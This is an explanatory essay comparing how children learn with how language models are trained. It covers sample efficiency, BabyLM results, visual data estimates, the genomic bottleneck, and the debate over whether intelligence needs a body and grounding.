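# Human-like learning in AI: body, experience, curiosity, other people, and whether scale alone is enough

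## How people learn, how AI models are trained, and what "scale" means

In AI research, human-like learning means learning as children do, from a modest amount of experience, in several ways at once, and without ever fully stopping. A toddler with a new toy pokes and shakes it to see what happens. She watches another child play with it and tries to do the same. She turns the key on the side when her father tells her to. Then she imagines other things the toy could be. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) uses a similar example and sorts it into learning through action, observation, communication and imagination. It puts equal emphasis on the fact that the child directs all of this herself, choosing what to attend to and when to stop watching and grab the toy.

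Large language models, the programs behind Claude and ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and they acquire their abilities in stages that engineers plan. Dupoux and colleagues compare the process to an assembly line that produces a machine unable to learn from its own experience. LeCun, one of those colleagues, has a stake in the comparison. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, he left Meta in 2025 and launched AMI Labs to build an alternative to language models. But AI developers describe the same stages in their own documents.

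### How engineers build a frontier model

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their day, disclose little about how they build them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has only a few paragraphs on training. They list the data sources as the public web, public and private datasets, and other models' output, and mention that "post-training" followed pretraining. The review *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, architecture, training data and methods of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, as undisclosed.

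Only open models are documented in detail. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six models, along with their data and code. The largest performs comparably to other strong open models, though its main weakness is expert-level science.

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers inside the neural network that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion weights and uses some 24 billion of them to process each token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which the model takes in and produces text.

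Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power (the field just says "compute"). The K2 Team trained the network to predict the next token in passages of about 8,000 tokens, which came from web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. For the largest model the passages added up to 15.1 trillion tokens. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong a prediction was. In the notation of Dupoux and colleagues, training looks for the weights $\theta^*$ that make the loss $L$ as small as possible on average over the data $D$:

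$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D} \; L(f_{\theta}(x_{\text{in}}), x_{\text{tar}})$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x_{\text{in}}$ is the part of an example given to the network, and $x_{\text{tar}}$ is the part it has to predict. With text, $x_{\text{in}}$ is the passage so far and $x_{\text{tar}}$ is the token that came next. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training program works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss and shifts the weight slightly that way. It then moves on to the next batch of text.

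People, not the model, choose the data $D$ in the formula. The K2 Team chose its mixture of sources by predicting which one would give the best scores on benchmarks (standard tests) at full size.

The model then goes through a shorter training stage on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material: long documents, worked reasoning, code, and records of models carrying out tasks. The team used this stage to extend the context window, the amount of input the model can take in at once, to 512,000 tokens.

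After that comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts and adjusts its behaviour according to reward. Dupoux and colleagues give the standard formula for what RL tries to make as large as possible. Written out step by step, it is the average, over many attempts, of this sum:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the learner's first action, $r_1$ the reward for its second, and so on to the last step $T$. The factor $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For a language model, the policy is the network itself, and an action might be a search query or a piece of code. Early on, the reward mostly came from people marking the answers they liked. Increasingly, as Transformer explains, it comes from automatic checks on tasks with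 clear right answers, such as running a program's tests.

*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes a small training run in which a model with 4 billion weights learned to direct a robot by writing short programs. The researchers picked 45 task instances. In each round, the training software drew 16 of these and had the model try each one eight times, for 128 attempts in all. It then adjusted the weights so that the model became more likely to repeat what had worked better than its other attempts at the same task. The model had no demonstrations to copy and did not choose which tasks it practised.

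The K2 Team ran its own RL separately in five domains: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and a mix of following instructions and knowing when not to answer. This produced five specialist copies of the model, which the team merged by combining their weights. The team then tested the merged model, found gaps, and trained it on demonstrations to fill them. For the largest model, RL took 4.7 days and training on demonstrations took 8.6. A toddler pokes, copies and listens within the same few minutes, but in K2's training each kind of learning has its own stage and its own data, and the engineers decide when to move to the next.

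### After release

After training, the weights stop changing. Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge from training ends in June 2026, and Anthropic published the system card on September 1, so the model can get news from that July only through its input.

Dupoux and colleagues' claim that AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially *nothing*" is right about the models' weights but too strong about their behaviour. Through in-context learning, a model can adapt to information in its current input without changing its weights. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game at the start of a conversation, a good model will follow them until the conversation ends, but it won't retain them afterwards unless other software has saved them.

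When an AI system behaves differently, often the software around the model has changed rather than the model itself. This software, called the harness, manages the model's memory, tools and sequence of steps. It can write notes to a file in one session and put them back into the input in the next. The choice of harness can matter a lot. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual test for AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools), reports that the model Kimi 2.6 scored near zero in the harness used for everything else, so it was run in a different harness with the same weights.

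Many copies of a model can also build on each other's saved work. Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Along the way, the agents proved 30,300 theorems and used them to prove harder ones. All of this progress could be stored in files without changing the model's weights.

Continual learning means learning from new experience over long periods without losing earlier abilities. The obvious method is to keep training a model's weights after release, but new training tends to damage abilities the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers disagree about whether giving the model notes and long inputs can achieve the same result.

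### The learning gap and the capability gap

Sample efficiency is how much ability a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Driving is the standard example. The Transformer article's writer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to get a Florida licence. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions of simulated ones. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours comes to 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven more than 100,000 times as far, not counting simulated miles.

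That ratio overstates the teenager's advantage. A sixteen-year-old has spent a childhood seeing, moving and riding in cars before the first lesson, and Waymo's total is the distance its cars have driven, which may be far more than the software needed to learn. People may also be efficient mainly at learning certain things. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that people might just be better "at learning the things that are relevant in the human world", which don't include predicting how a protein folds. Still, no plausible correction brings the ratio down from 100,000 to near one.

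The learning gap is the difference between how people and AI systems acquire abilities, including how much experience they need. The capability gap is the difference between what people and AI systems can do, however they learned to do it. The two are easy to confuse, and recent mathematics shows how much they can differ.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar Millennium Prize Problem that asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reported considerable controversy around the announcement, but the proof had passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician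 just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found the proof while working with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026). People contributed to both results, but mathematicians working without AI had made far less progress on these problems.

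The amount of text used to train the models behind the proofs is not public. The largest K2-Horizon model, which was not used for either proof, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and it would be surprising if the stronger models had needed much less. A person who read for eight hours a day for seventy years, at 250 words a minute, would read about three billion words, or roughly four billion tokens. The K2-Horizon model was trained on more than 3,000 times as much. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and reached their answer 88 hours after the first of them started. Reading all of that at the same rate would take a person about thirty lifetimes.

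So in parts of mathematics the capability gap has closed or reversed, while the learning gap is as wide as ever. Someone who only wants the theorems can ignore the learning gap, but it is much harder to ignore where experience is scarce or expensive, as it is for a robot that has to learn by dropping things.

### Three meanings of "scale alone"

Much of the argument over human-like learning is about whether AI needs it or whether scale alone would be enough. People mean at least three different things by this question, and the answer can differ between them.

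The narrowest meaning of "scale" is *a larger version of the same pretraining*, with more weights, text and compute, where the model still learns to predict the next token. In a controlled version of this, the K2 Team pretrained four models of different sizes on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, and found that their normalised losses followed nearly identical curves. Such regularities make possible scaling laws, which are measured curves that relate a model's performance to its size, data or compute. These laws concern the loss, and forecasting the loss doesn't by itself tell us which abilities will come with it. LeCun's best-known remark about scale, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", fits this meaning best, although he also doubts the design of language models.

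In a wider sense, scale means *more compute and data for the whole current recipe*, including RL, tools, harnesses and the compute a model uses while it works on a question. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of language models since 2018, traces this change in what developers scale to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. OpenAI showed that training a model to reason at length, and then letting it generate more tokens per question, raised its scores in mathematics and coding. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, the best scores rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026, but we can't tell from those scores how much of the gain came from pretraining, RL or the harness. The claim that scaling solved Navier–Stokes needs this wider meaning, because it refers to 10,000 agents communicating for four days, which is very different from just making a text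 predictor bigger.

The wider meaning of "scale" is a problem because the recipe keeps changing. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said that existing techniques might "just scale up" to general intelligence "with some innovation", and has put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. Whether that would count as scaling depends on how much innovation "some" covers. If every new training method becomes part of the current recipe as soon as it works, the recipe can never turn out to be insufficient.

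In its broadest sense, "scale" means giving any general method more compute. This is close to what the RL researcher Rich Sutton called the Bitter Lesson, that general methods using a lot of compute usually beat attempts to build human ways of thinking into a machine. It isn't specific to language models. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat specialised programs at chess and other games in 2017 without being given example games to learn from. David Silver, who worked on it, has since raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence that learns from experience, with no human data to imitate, though he expects other kinds of AI to do well too. If Ineffable succeeds, that would be evidence for scale in this sense, but not for larger pretraining.

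Much the same holds for world models, the internal models that predict what will happen next, often as a result of the agent's own action. LeCun's company is betting on them. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds world models, told Transformer that the current general-purpose ones are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to the small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Reaching the equivalent of GPT-3 would take far more data, in this case first-person video of people doing ordinary things. Startups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing the laundry.

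## How much data children and models need

Children hear far fewer words than language models read. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates that a child hears 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with a rough ceiling of 30 to 40 million by age three. A child at the low end of the monthly range has heard fewer than 4 million by that age. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) estimates a child's total input by age 13 at about 100 million words, with a range of 50 to 200 million.

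These ranges are wide partly because families and cultures differ so much in how they talk to children. Tseltal Mayan toddlers in Mexico hear roughly a third as much speech directed at them as North American toddlers, yet they start saying single words and combining words at the usual ages. A child may therefore need less speech than the averages suggest.

Models, by contrast, have been trained on more and more data. In 2023 Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens, and its successor Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, which is now near the low end for a large model.

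An English word is about 1.3 tokens, though this depends on how a developer splits text. Motif's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under other developers' systems. At 1.3 tokens per word, DeepSeek's larger run is about 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times what a person hears by age 13. The ratio is about 100,000 for Motif 3 and about 14,000 for Llama 2. *Baby Geniuses*, Oppenheimer's (2026) profile of the psychologist Chen Yu, gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000, which is about right for Llama 2 and Motif 3 but too low for the largest current runs.

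Most of that text has little to do with learning to talk, because a model also learns programming, mathematics and law. A fairer comparison counts the text a model needs to learn one ability. Researchers usually choose grammar because it has a standard test, called BLiMP. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets the item right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In *Reading Without a Reader*, a small model with 410 million weights reached 80.5% after about 230 billion words, which is still more than 2,000 times as many as a child hears growing up.

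### Training models on a child's share of words

Since 2023, the yearly BabyLM Challenge has tested whether models need that much text. Entrants may train on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) estimates that children hear 10 million words in their first two to five years and 100 million by about age 12.

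Far less text is enough for grammar. On the contest's leaderboard in May 2026, the best English BLiMP score with 100 million words was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The 410-million-weight model needed 230 billion words to reach about the same score. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the 2025 entries were comparable on BLiMP to a Llama model with 70 billion weights. In the 10-million-word track, the 12-million-weight model in *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) scored 71%, six points above a standard baseline ten times its size.

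EWoK, by contrast, tests world knowledge by having the model tell plausible everyday situations from implausible ones, and guessing scores 50%. The model trained on 100 million words in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) had the top EWoK score in its track, at 59.5%. Charpentier and colleagues found that the 2025 entries fell short of people on GLUE, a set of reading and inference tasks. They also singled out a workshop paper on whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

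Many teams tried curriculum learning, which orders text from simple to complex, but it rarely helped. Changes to the network or the training objective worked better, though they were not especially childlike. One 2025 winner repeatedly hid the words its model was worst at predicting and trained the model to fill them in. Even so, no entry in that year's 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner, which the organisers had included as a baseline. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry that ranked first in that track when submitted, 11 points above the baseline, after training on text that the researchers had summarised and translated.

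Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, doubt that these results reveal much about children. They point out that a model that makes ten passes over 100 million words has processed a billion, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The training text also isn't much like what children hear. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track used no speech directed at children, and studies that use more of it get mixed results. BLiMP may also overstate models' grasp of grammar, since it pairs each ungrammatical sentence with a correct version, and people can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without one.

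These are good objections to treating a BabyLM model as a model of a child, but they weaken the narrower finding about quantity less. Repetition accounts for at most a factor of ten, while the original gap was a factor of thousands. A general-purpose network can apparently learn much of English grammar from roughly as much language as a teenager has heard.

With much less data, models do worse even on grammar. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained a separate model on each of 20 English-speaking families' talk, transcribed from head cameras worn by young children. The average family's transcripts had about 142,000 tokens, and the standard model scored 55% on Zorro, a grammar test built like BLiMP but with a simpler vocabulary. Pooling all 20 families gave 2.8 million tokens and raised the score to 67%, but the pooled model still scored at chance on EWoK. The pooled corpus in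 *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) is larger, at 4.67 million words, but a young child may hear tens of millions. Nobody has yet trained a model on everything one child heard, because no complete recording exists.

### Children speed up

Frank's explanation for the gap is that children become better learners as they go. At first they are not very efficient, and a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it. A few years later, the same child may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

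To measure the change, Frank used vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in repeatedly for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, child $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ that grows with age $t$:

$$\theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \log(t/a_0) + \log H$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the child's baseline efficiency, $a_0$ is a reference age, $H$ is a constant for waking hours, and $\kappa_i$, the important term, is the acceleration. The child becomes likely to say a word once $\theta_i$ exceeds that word's difficulty, and the odds of saying it grow in proportion to $t^{\kappa}$. If $\kappa$ is 1, every hour of listening counts equally and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. Frank estimated $\kappa$ at 10.6 to 13.3, and even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

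Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words from recordings of children's conversations, about as many as a three-year-old has heard, and estimated the same exponent for each word. It was near 1, so later text counted for no more than earlier text.

There is reason for some caution because Frank fitted curves to existing data and did not run an experiment. The checklists also record what children say, so a child who has just learned to pronounce things will appear to learn many words at once. But an exponent of 10 is so far from 1 that these problems would have to be very large to explain the difference. Frank suggests that the exponent is high because children's memory and processing speed improve as the brain matures, and because they use the language they already know to work out what new words mean.

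In-context learning lets language models pick up a new word from one or two examples, but this ability appears late in training. The BabyLM organisers tried to test entries by putting instructions and examples in the input, but found that models trained on so little data couldn't use them reliably. They cite evidence that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about 20 to 40 childhoods of speech.

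### The data that comes in through the eyes

Yann LeCun thinks that counting words misses most of what a child learns from. His comparison starts from the text on the internet, about $10^{14}$ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read, as The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports. He sets this against a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours, with about one megabyte a second passing along the optic nerve, the figures quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*. The sum is:

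$$16{,}000 \text{ hours} \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 10^6 \text{ bytes} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes}$$

At two megabytes a second, the child's total would be $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. Either way, the child has taken in about as many bytes as a large language model does in training. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, come to $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ bytes.

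The rate is on the high side. Other estimates for the optic nerve run from 1 to 10 megabits a second, which gives between $7 \times 10^{12}$ and $7 \times 10^{13}$ bytes by age four. This doesn't defeat the argument, because even the lowest figure is more than 10,000 times the size of a childhood's speech written out as text.

The bigger problem is that the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour receives several gigabytes at LeCun's rate but learns almost nothing, because each second is nearly identical to the last. Text is also repetitive, but much less so, and developers remove many of the duplicates before training. LeCun himself wants AI systems to predict an abstract summary of a scene and ignore the details that nobody could predict. If that is the right way to learn from video, a good learner should discard much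 of the $10^{14}$ bytes.

Blind children learn to talk and reason with little or no visual input, so large amounts of visual data can't be what makes human learning efficient in general. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argued that any comparison between humans and models should include blind and deafblind people and count the images that current models train on. I think the calculation supports the narrower claim that a sighted child has a great deal of data about how objects look and move, of a kind that text mostly lacks, but it does not explain how a child learns a language from a few million words.

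Unlike cameras, children also choose what to look at. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of video and speech from one boy's head camera, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of his waking hours during that period. The model learned to match words such as "ball" and "crib" to pictures, and picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. So a small part of one child's experience contains enough information to connect some words to things. But the boy had already decided where to turn his head and what to pick up, and the model had no part in those choices.

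Chen Yu, the psychologist Oppenheimer profiles, studies those decisions. His laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin is an apartment with nearly 30 cameras in its walls and ceiling, where parents and children wear eye trackers while they play. Early recordings of his own children showed him that they often couldn't see what he was pointing at. In a later study, parents read picture books to their toddlers, and the children's pointing did more than their parents' to clarify what a word meant. Children learned a word more efficiently when they had been the ones to direct attention to the picture. Yu says that "our actions and interactions help create the right information to learn from".

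Yu's group has also trained object-recognition models on footage from head cameras worn by children and, separately, by their parents. In a 2018 experiment with Sven Bambach, David Crandall and Linda Smith, the children's footage produced better models, although the children and parents had been in the same room with the same toys. Toddlers hold things close to their faces and turn them over, so their footage has many large, clear views of an object and more unusual views. Some of a child's efficiency therefore comes from the quality of the data, which a count of words or bytes would not measure.

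### What the learner already has

The learner driver in the Waymo comparison brings a childhood of experience to the first lesson. At 14 waking hours a day, a sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 80,000 hours. Waymo's 200 million miles, at 30 miles an hour, come to almost 7 million hours. If we count the teenager's whole childhood as driving practice, which heavily favors the machine, the ratio of Waymo's practice to the teenager's falls from more than 100,000 to about 80. Adding Waymo's billions of simulated miles would raise it again to around a thousand. Childhood experience could therefore account for a large part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

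Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave another reply in a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He accepted that models are less sample-efficient than humans. But a language model starts from random weights, while a baby's brain comes with much of its structure in place, so he suggested treating pretraining as something between human evolution and human learning. On this view, comparing pretraining with childhood alone is misleading, because pretraining also has to provide some of the structure that evolution gives a baby. In-context learning would then fall between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

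Babies certainly do not start blank. Within minutes of birth, as Transformer notes, newborns prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face over other patterns. The question is how much evolution can pass on this way, and the size of the genome sets a limit. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, so each carries two bits:

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} \approx 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 0.8 \text{ gigabytes}$$

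Probably only around a tenth of the human genome has a function that natural selection preserves, and that tenth guides the development of the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, a full wiring list would take about 12,000 gigabytes, some 16,000 times the size of the whole genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has called this limit on what the genome can specify the genomic bottleneck. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion weights, which at one byte each take up nearly 500 times as much space as the genome.

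So evolution can't have given babies anything like a set of pretrained weights, because the genome has no room for a vocabulary or an encyclopedia. It could hold a good learning procedure: the brain's general layout, a few biases such as the one for faces, what feels rewarding, and a timetable for maturing. A small specification can have a large effect. The code that trains a language model is tiny next to the finished weights, and the BabyLM results show that a better training method can greatly reduce the data needed. The timetable for maturing might partly explain Frank's acceleration.

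Amodei's analogy is therefore half right. It explains well why a network that starts from random weights should need more data than a baby. But a model also learns facts and words in pretraining, and a child has to learn those within one lifetime, from perhaps a hundred-thousandth as much language. Grammar is a disputed case. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out grammar without inborn constraints on what a grammar can be. BabyLM models learn much of grammar with none of it built in, which weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, because the models train on the same text repeatedly and score lower than humans.

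Patel also asked Amodei why AI companies spend so much on practice environments that teach models to use particular programs, if pretraining plays the part of evolution and a trained model then learns quickly in context. Amodei replied that the aim is to train on enough variety for the model to generalise beyond the skills it practised, as happened when pretraining moved from narrow collections of text to the whole internet. He may be right, but he is also conceding that in-context learning does not yet teach a model everything a new employee learns in the first month.

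The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that brains learn efficiently because they are so large relative to the data they get. A teenager with 100 trillion connections who has heard 100 million words has about a million connections per word. DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about one weight for every 20 tokens. A huge network trained on little data is usually expected to memorise the data and fail to generalise. Gwern proposes that very large learning steps on small, varied data could push such a network past memorising and into more general solutions, but it would perform poorly until late in training and remember details badly. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" to be right, but it could be tested by training a model with trillions of weights for relatively few steps and measuring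 how well it handles arithmetic and hard images.

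## Whether intelligence needs a body

Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which an agent senses and acts. A language model has no body, and some researchers think this rules out general intelligence, however much data and compute its developers add. Others think a body makes learning easier but isn't necessary. Still others think the important thing is to act on something and see the result, which a computer program can also do.

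### What a body could contribute

A body gives a learner control over what it senses, as it did for the toddlers in Chen Yu's studies when they turned toys over and held them close. It also gives feedback on the learner's own actions. When a person turns her head, the image of the room slides across her eyes even if nothing in the room moves. Her nervous system can predict the slide from the command it sent to her neck muscles, so any motion the prediction doesn't account for must come from something else moving. A learner that gets the same images without the commands has more trouble telling its own movement from movement around it.

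Acting helps to separate causes from correlations as well. A falling barometer needle is good evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{needle low}) > P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{needle low}))$$

Barometer readings alone give the chance of a storm when someone sees a low needle, but not the chance when someone forces the needle low. A learner that can move the needle will discover the second probability after a few tries. Reading helps too, since people write down what happened when they tried things, but a learner that can only read depends on someone having already run the experiment.

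Finally, a body gives the learner something to lose. Hunger and injury matter to an animal without anyone having to define a reward. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio goes further and argues that rational thought depends on the processes that regulate the body and keep it alive.

### The kitten carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to isolate the effect of self-movement. They raised kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk, and its movement pulled the other along through a mechanical linkage. Both got equivalent visual stimulation, but only the walking kitten saw the scene change because of its own steps.

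Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had ridden showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement is crucial for developing visual skills. In a later experiment, Held's team let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kittens passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other, so riding had not simply made them timid or inactive.

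Other laboratories had trouble replicating the original study, according to *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020). One team suspected that the passengers had done worse just because they paid less attention. It gave some non-walking kittens toy cars to watch on a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. The kittens that paid more attention could tell the depths apart without having walked, while kittens raised in similar light without the toy cars or go-cart could not. The two-eye experiment doesn't answer this objection, because a kitten may pay less attention whenever it rides.

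*Where Is the Action in Perception?* makes a different criticism, that the passengers may have seen the drop perfectly well and lacked only a learned link between what they saw and how to move.

In Held's experiments on adults, people wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways adapted if they walked about, but not if an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. Later studies also challenged these results. Some found no difference between active and passive movement, and a few found adaptation without any movement. According to Bermejo and colleagues, researchers came to think that self-generated movement helps but isn't essential.

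The kitten carousel experiment is decent evidence that a learner benefits from control over its own experience, or at least from the attention that comes with control. It can't show that intelligence needs a body, because both kittens had one and the skill it tested was getting around safely.

### The grounding problem and the claim that a body is necessary

The philosophical argument for a body starts with how words get their meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked this question about symbols in general, and imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese, so the learner can never find out which character means "horse". This is the symbol grounding problem, where grounding means connecting words and internal representations to the things they are about. Harnad's answer is that some words have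 to connect to their objects through the senses and action, and people can then define other words in terms of those.

A model trained only on text seems able to connect words only to other words. Harnad argues in *Language writ large* that models such as ChatGPT completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and he suggests that they do so well anyway because of constraints inherent in human language that appear at very large scale. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* is more agnostic, noting that informed people disagree even about how much grounding matters to meaning in humans.

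In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, written after a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. They note that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that human abilities are continuous with those of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees. They also argue that an agent needs to explore a complex environment, and be changed by it, to understand it and acquire a meaningful set of rewards. In their view, language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and a body may be the key to the "actual" kind.

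I don't find the first two reasons persuasive. Every agreed example of intelligence is also made of living cells, but few AI researchers conclude that cells are necessary. Evolution shows one route to intelligence, and there may be others. Distinguishing simulated from actual intelligence requires a test that could tell them apart, and mathematics doesn't provide one, since a proof that passes a computer check is an actual proof. The point about exploration is much better, but it is a reason to think that a learner must interact with something, and a body is only one way to do that.

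Three different claims are in play here:

- *A body is necessary.* No system without a body, physical or simulated, can be generally intelligent.
- *A body is useful.* It makes some kinds of learning much faster or cheaper.
- *Interaction is necessary.* A learner must act in an environment with consistent rules and see what happens, but the environment could be a physics simulator, a programming terminal or a proof checker.

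People often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. The kitten experiment, for example, supports the claim that a body is useful and perhaps the claim that interaction is necessary. Definitions add to the confusion. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it gets inputs through sensors, acts on its surroundings and persists through time, though they also expect it to have a body with physical constraints. A software agent that runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the fault comes close to meeting this definition but lacks such a body.

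### What text-trained models have learned about the senses

If grounding in a body matters to meaning, a lack of it should show most in words for things people sense and do. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with about 4,442 English words that thousands of people had already rated. Six of the 18 rating scales measured how much people experience a thing through each sense, including the internal sense of one's own body. Five measured how much they experience it by moving the foot, hand, mouth, head or torso. The other seven covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to picture.

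The researchers gave four models the same instructions as the human raters and ran each model four times. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also trained on images. The researchers then tested whether each model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another. Across the four models, they found no credible evidence that the model did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and movement cases.

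Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the results were worst for movement. People seldom write about how they move, so a model has less text to learn from, and knowledge of movement may depend more on physical experience.

Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely tied to sight, and that relationship explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between scales. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM, it explained only 26%. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported correlations with people's visual ratings of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4, where 1 would mean the model ranked the words exactly as people do. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to images.

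A cleaner comparison is between a text model and a vision model built on top of it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared four such pairs in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, using 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a scene. One asks whether the elbows are higher or lower than the hips when someone stands with hands behind the back. Adding vision raised accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points on average. The best of the 30 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, against 86% for people. That model dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current systems, but the small gain from vision is harder to dismiss. Learning to label pictures may not teach a model much about how it feels to have a body.

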